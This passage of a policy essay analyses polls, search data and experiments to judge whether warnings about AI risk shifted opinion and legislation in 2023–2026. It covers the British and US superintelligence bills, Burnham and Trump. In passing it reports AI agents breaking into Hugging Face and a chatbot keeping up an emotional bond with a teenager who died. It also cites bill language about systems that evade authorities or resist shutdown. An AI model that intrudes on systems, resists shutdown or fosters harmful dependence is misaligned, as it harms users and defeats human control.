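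Even if seeing risk does lead people to support slowing AI development, the risk they saw may not have come from warnings about extinction. Average agreement that AI was likely to cause extinction was 3.86, slightly below the midpoint of the scale, while agreement that it might harm future generations was 5.07. A respondent could score high on risk while thinking mainly of jobs or surveillance. Respondents who reported more exposure to AI systems and to news about AI saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11) and were less supportive of slowing development. The exposure measure mixes using AI with reading about it, so enthusiasts who use it daily may account for this.

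The experiments are better evidence of cause and suggest a modest effect. The five headlines Hoes and Gilardi showed people raised ratings of existential risk by 7% of the scale. If a warning raised agreement with all four AIMS statements by that much, or 0.42 points, and the whole correlation were causal, support for a ban would rise by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

### What people searched for

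Search data are useful because they don't depend on survey questions. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, a November 2023 meeting of governments on AI safety in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. That month the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, and court records quoted by PolitiFact show that the chatbot had told him it was still listening and still his friend.

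Trippenbach and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to harm they can imagine happening to their own children. The timing fits that explanation, and so do the results of their message test, where children came second. But few people who had just read about Hinton's resignation would search for "AI extinction" rather than his name. Services such as Google Trends also usually report searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large spike can make everything before it look like zero. Some of the searches in late August may also have come from American students returning to school and writing essays about AI regulation.

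More importantly, searches are a poor guide to concern. Pew recorded its 14-point rise in concern over the same months of 2023 when hardly anybody searched for these terms. Searches may be a better measure of whether people are curious enough to do something, and by that measure the warnings of 2023 did badly.

### What could explain the changes?

Warnings about AI and people's own use of it could explain the timing of the 2023 rise in concern equally well. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came between Pew's two surveys, and ChatGPT also became famous in those months.

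Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results by age, which help a little.

| Age | Concerned, Dec 2022 | Concerned, 2023 | Concerned, 2024 | Concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
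| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

In 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. This looks more like a response to the news than to chatbot use. If chatbot use had been the main cause, concern should have risen most among the young, who use AI far more than older people do. The news included the scientists' warnings, but also stories about cheating, lost jobs and the technology itself, and answers to Pew's question don't show which of these raised concern.

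After 2024, by contrast, concern rose by 16 points among people under 30 and fell by nine among those aged 50 to 64, so the national figure hardly changed.

Fear for jobs is the explanation that best fits the change in opinion. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points, the largest rise in any age group, and the youngest workers are the ones looking for entry-level posts. Other polls found the same trend. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses while their concern about AI fell, so jobs can't be the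 whole explanation. YouGov found another exception in 2025, when concern about extinction rose while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

Personal use of AI grew over the same period. Fox News found that 48% of voters used it at least monthly in December 2025, six points more than in June, and that voters under 30 were three times as likely to do so as those over 65. Pew Research Center (2026) reports substantial growth in chatbot use since summer 2024, although it changed its question in between. Young people may have become more worried because they had seen what the tools do. Pew found that they were as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as helped it. The AIMS result is evidence against this explanation, since people with more exposure to AI were less worried in 2023, but early users were probably keener on AI than later ones.

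Warnings are another possible cause of young people's concern. Channels such as Species and AI in Context gained large audiences in these years, and YouTube viewers are probably younger than newspaper readers. However, none of these polls asked people what they had watched. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. If videos about extinction were the main reason for young people's concern, we might expect more of them to want the government to act, since many of the videos come from groups that campaign for laws.

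The effect of data centres on opinion is harder to test, because no comparable poll exists from 2023. In one poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29% of people said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. But young people pay fewer household bills than their parents, so electricity is unlikely to explain why young people's concern has risen most. Worry about energy prices in general has other causes. In Pew Research Center's surveys, it rose from 43% in January 2026 to 74% in October, after the United States entered a military conflict with Iran.

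The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain any of the changes in concern in the table. Pew finished its latest wave on 28 June, and the Hugging Face attack began on 11 July. In September, CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. The incidents may have alarmed people, but people might have given the same answers in June, when nobody had asked these questions. Only Gallup's monthly question had the same wording before and after the attack, and its result rose from under 0.5% to 1%, a difference of perhaps ten people in a poll of that size.

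## Does public communication change what lawmakers do?

Most American voters want the government to regulate AI, but only about 1% name technology as the country's most important problem, so a lawmaker who does nothing risks losing few votes. Warnings about AI could still change the law in three ways.

Voters who hear a warning about AI may press their representatives to act. If they do, lawmakers should get more calls and letters about AI after a popular film, and those whose constituents watched it in large numbers should change their positions more than their colleagues do. Lawmakers may also hear a warning directly, at a briefing or on a podcast. Researchers could test this effect by briefing a randomly chosen half of a legislature and comparing how the two halves vote. Finally, a warning may make a proposal respectable, so that politicians can support it without seeming eccentric. This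 effect is the hardest to prove because it reaches everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. The best evidence would be politicians who avoided an idea until prominent people endorsed it, then adopted it and cited the endorsement.

Lawmakers' own explanations for their decisions are useful but not neutral, because a senator would probably rather credit worried parents than the campaign group that sent her a draft bill.

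### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports what seems to be the only experiment on how lawmakers respond to messages about AI. In late 2021 the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only basic background on the think tank. All three kinds came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

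Every email invited the office to a webinar for state legislators. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link, registered or attended. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, too small a difference to conclude that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add, in their London School of Economics article *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of party.

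These are relative increases, so the absolute increase depends on how many offices responded to the control emails. If 10 in every 100 did, a story would have raised the number to about 13, but if only two did, it would have raised it to fewer than three. The control emails also offered little beyond a link to the think tank's website, so part of the effect may be that people prefer almost any article to a page about an organization.

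A click on an email shows attention, not support, and the person who clicked may have been a legislator's assistant. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) report in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Legislators may react differently to AI, on which fewer of them have firm views, but campaigners shouldn't assume that an email persuades the people who open it.

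In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which state legislators received research about pending proposals and examined whether it affected their support. Repeating this design with warnings about AI would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done so. The emails in the AI experiment did not mention extinction, and the researchers sent them a year before ChatGPT came out. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy were the most responsive, and there are probably few such states left.

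### What changed in 2023

Local US officials became much more supportive of AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, far more than chance would explain. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided over whether the effects would be good or bad, but in 2023, 55% expected bad effects and 22% expected good ones.

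The second survey took place in May and June 2023, amid the scientists' warnings. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out since the first survey, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of such influences. The officials may have been responding to their voters, to the scientists or to their own use of chatbots. Their support also committed them to little, since 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

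State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and enacted 14. Many of the new laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as profiling, police work and deepfakes in political advertising, which suggests that extinction was not the legislators' main concern. If the scientists' warnings contributed to this activity, they did so by drawing legislators' attention to AI, and legislators then chose the parts of it they already knew how to regulate.

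Some older evidence suggests that lawmakers follow the public's attention. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress tended to do so soon afterwards. This pattern held for tweets about AI in general and about its economic benefits, but not for tweets about its ethical risks. Members of Congress may not have needed the public to raise that subject, since by Schiff's count 28% of their tweets about AI mentioned ethical or social issues, compared with 5% of the public's.

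Schiff warns that his method can show little about causes. A news story might lead ordinary people to tweet on Monday and a congressional press office to tweet on Wednesday, without either influencing the other. *Bottom Up?* applied similar methods to more than 122 million messages on all kinds of issues and found both national and local influences on state legislators. According to PoliSciData, the legislators responded reliably to debates in Congress and strongly to the public in their own states, but only moderately to regional media. If this applies to AI, a campaign that gets one U.S. senator talking about the issue may reach state legislators through that senator.

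### The road to Bletchley Park

The clearest case of a leader quoting one of the 2023 warnings comes from Britain. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He read the statement aloud in a speech on 26 October. The following week, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

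Heads of government had rarely discussed human extinction from AI in formal speeches. Sunak could do so partly because he was quoting a statement by hundreds of experts, as its organisers had hoped. This is good evidence that the statement made the subject respectable.

It is weaker evidence that the statement caused the summit. In April the government had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most powerful models. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of their meeting mentioned "existential threats". Governments also rarely come up with the idea for a summit and announce it within eight days. The three company heads may have influenced Sunak more in private than by signing the statement. He also wanted Britain to lead in technology after leaving the European Union, and a summit served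 that aim whether or not he feared extinction.

After the warnings, Britain set up a permanent body to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute, but did not pass a law in response. Sunak said he would not rush to regulate in the same speech in which he quoted the warnings.

Two days before the summit, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. The policy depended on Biden's concern, and it ended after 15 months when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

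### A British bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI, the campaign group that sponsored the SciShow episode, also lobbies members of Parliament directly. On 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked in the House of Lords whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and opened by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

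Other lawmakers gave different sources for their concern. Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, had opened a debate by quoting the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who had warned of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control (text at Parallel Parliament). In a passage published by Westminster Brief, a peer mentions the film *Ex Machina* and says he became interested in the subject decades ago after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. He then asks the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. ControlAI's campaign is very unlikely to have created an interest that old, but it may have helped turn it into specific demands.

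The Labour MP Alex Sobel argued for regulating superintelligence in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published on 15 December 2025 by LabourList, a Labour news site. He wrote it seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before any of the other incidents of summer 2026, so the breach cannot explain why he took up the subject. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

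A bill has to define superintelligence, which films and podcasts can leave vague. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Sobel's bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can evade, displace or disable the people in authority. The definition does not depend on intelligence, so a system that was poor at most tasks but extraordinarily good at hacking might fall under the ban. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning anything that could be used to build such a system.

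The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Stuart Russell spoke to a small audience in Westminster that included some MPs. According to Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, he said a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best outcome to expect if governments did not regulate AI. On 11 September ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Fifteen of the signatories were former ministers, and one, Robin Butler, used to run the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

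Miotti, who founded ControlAI, presents the letter as part of the momentum that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic three days earlier. Coxon's post may have persuaded some people to sign. But he resigned on the day Sobel introduced the bill, and ControlAI would have wanted a letter of support even if he had not resigned. More than 100 parliamentarians had already backed ControlAI's milder call for binding regulation by December 2025, and Sobel put the number at over 125 shortly before he introduced his bill. Most of them therefore signed up before the summer's incidents. Their support is good evidence that patient lobbying can make a proposal respectable, though a backbencher risks very little by signing a letter.

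Some lawmakers responded to the warnings without mentioning any help from ControlAI. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter calling for the United Nations to intervene. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, he argued that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. That is sensible for a politician who cannot judge the science, and it suggests that a warning can affect someone who does not fully believe it.

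The government refused to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that they were struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

Without government support, a bill from an individual MP almost never becomes law. Sobel's was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, because five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, wrote that the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake would lead the first Commons debate on the subject. It is unclear why Davies called this debate the first, since Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons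 debate*, had announced one for the evening of 26 October, at which Lake was to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement.

### Why Burnham changed course

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out principles under which people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene, developers should report risks and incidents promptly, and independent experts should check their work. The plan also calls for preventing criminals and other hostile users from getting access to AI.

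Burnham will use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement, as the September letter asked, but he has not proposed a ban on superintelligence, the letter's other request. His reasons differed from the campaign's. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cites a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI would outrun human control. He also cites a cyberattack the previous week that he said AI tools had assisted and that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

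Commentators gave the same explanation. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it had taken the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". According to the Financial Times, AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July.

The government scientists at the institute addressed their warning letter to the person who had to decide. Burnham published it after he received it, so it began as a private briefing. This fits the idea that lawmakers respond to what they hear directly. But the institute exists because of decisions the government made in 2023. If that year's public warnings helped create the institute, they may have influenced Burnham through it three years later. A ten-minute experiment could not detect an effect that delayed.

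Burnham also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. Gallup found almost no growth among Americans over the summer. British voters may differ, or Burnham may have been thinking of the ministers, officials and journalists he talks to.

### Sanders and the scientists

Bernie Sanders both speaks publicly about AI risk and makes law, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. By spring 2026 he had appeared in a viral video about the threat from superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. In June he introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money into a public fund. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, then invited Hinton and others to brief his colleagues in private.

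MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, but Sanders probably only announced it that day. Mynet reported about a week later that he still planned to introduce it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled it on 23 September.

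Casar and Sanders would go much further than Sobel:

| | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Alex Sobel | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar |
| What it would ban | Systems that can seriously damage national security by disabling or evading human authorities | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could overthrow governments or resist shutdown |
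| Other advanced AI | Monitoring and restriction of "precursors" | A pause until a new federal agency has safety rules |
| Other countries | Britain must seek an international ban | The US must seek international agreements and may use export controls |
| Status in late November 2026 | No government support; probably not debated | In committee in both chambers |

Under the American bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and courts could dissolve companies. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause in the bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside researchers think GPT-4 used about twice that in 2023, so the pause would cover every leading model. The definition of superintelligence may also be wider than the sponsors intend, and a court might apply the permanent ban to a system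 that only matches people at many tasks.

The sponsors prominently cite scientists' warnings when explaining their position. Sanders suggested in a November post that Congress should do everything in its power because leading scientists fear losing control of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants the same ban, asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn lawmakers, according to Common Dreams. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill when Sanders unveiled it. But his office mainly cited the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify it. It added that the companies had not stopped, although they had said they would if their systems became unsafe.

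The videos are poor evidence that communication changed Sanders's mind, because he made them himself, and a politician who invites a researcher to appear on camera is probably already interested. Sanders has also attacked large corporations throughout his career, and he proposed taxing the AI companies before he proposed banning superintelligence. The warnings may have changed what he wanted to do about companies he already distrusted. Elections gave him another motive, since several possible 2028 presidential candidates published their own AI plans in the same weeks.

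ControlAI was also involved in this bill, as an adviser according to Mynet. Miotti says ControlAI has given its own draft to congressional offices of both parties. The two must differ, because Miotti says his draft would not slow down AI in general, while the Sanders bill would pause all the most powerful systems.

The evidence of influence would be stronger if lawmakers with no previous interest in AI changed their positions after watching the videos or attending Hinton's briefing, but nobody seems to have tracked this. Republicans and Democrats did jointly sponsor an AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require companies to keep the ability to turn off increasingly autonomous systems. Bipartisan sponsorship of a narrow measure that addresses the same fear is some reason to think that a wider group of lawmakers now takes the danger seriously.

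The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The next Congress would be friendlier to the bill, because Democrats won control of both chambers in November. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The White House hears the warnings and declines

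The warnings reached Donald Trump, but he publicly dismissed them. By September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all publicly called for more oversight, some of his allies wanted the government to approve powerful models before release, and most Republican voters agreed. Trump replied in a post that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

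On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and not enforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding. His administration mostly justifies its approach by citing the race with China. It also spends little on checking AI models. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

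People in the two countries heard many of the same scientists and learned of the same attack on Hugging Face, but their leaders reached nearly opposite conclusions. Evidently a warning alone does not determine what leaders do, because they weigh it against what they already want. Trump wants to win the AI race. Burnham had less to give up, since none of the companies leading the race is British-owned (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company). He had also just had to deal with an attack on a government department.

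The warnings may still have had some effect in Washington, since without them the companies might have seen no reason to sign anything. The accord could be a concession to public pressure, but it could equally be a way to avoid a law. If the White House later cites it as a reason to reject legislation, that would suggest the latter. Miotti sees progress in a remark by the vice president, J. D. Vance, who told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Trump, meanwhile, told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would now be called "super intelligence", which strips the campaigners' term of its meaning by applying it to all AI.

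### Money and the 2026 elections

The industry has also spent money on elections, as well as making arguments. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Meta backs other super PACs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that such committees call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want safeguards.

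Concern about AI rose most in 2023, before campaign groups were paying many creators. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has started his own super PAC, still blames consumers' negative view of AI on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex." Both he and the campaigners benefit from exaggerating the effect of the campaigns described above, because it lets him treat public opinion as something a few rich donors manufactured and helps the campaigners ask those donors for more money.

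The November elections cannot show whether the industry's spending worked. A president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, and voters were much more worried about prices than about AI, so the Democratic victory is little evidence of what either side's money achieved. A committee's win rate is not much better evidence, since committees often back people who are likely to win anyway. Spending can also work in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked for sponsoring an AI bill may quietly drop her own. A useful study would compare similar legislators who did and did not face such spending, and follow the bills they sponsored afterwards.

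Voters decided some questions about AI directly. Landes reports that about 45 local ballot measures concerned data centres and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. These voters were mostly concerned about bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Their votes give lawmakers a good reason to regulate where companies build data centres, but they are not votes against superintelligence. After the election, Sanders asked the new majority for a moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Combining these demands may attract more supporters to the ban, or it may let opponents treat all three as hostility to technology.

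Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. She thinks this undermines the response to AI at a time when its effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint resembles the distraction hypothesis but concerns governments rather than the public. The experiments showing that readers can worry about bias and extinction at once do not refute it, because a policymaker who rejects "AI safety" as an opponent's cause may also reject rules on biased software.

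Hickok's view has some support. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how early AI policymaking in the United States, which appeared bipartisan, became partisan. But they first submitted the paper in January 2025, months before the industry's largest committee, Leading the Future, existed, so that committee cannot have started the process. The division over superintelligence also does not follow party lines closely. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasts that Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders are all "fighting for the same thing", and the kill switch bill has sponsors from both parties. For now the sharper split is between the White House and a mixed group of its critics. Hickok's fear would be easier to confirm if bills on biased hiring software or facial recognition began to fail in legislatures where they used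 to pass, and if their opponents cited the fight over superintelligence as the reason.
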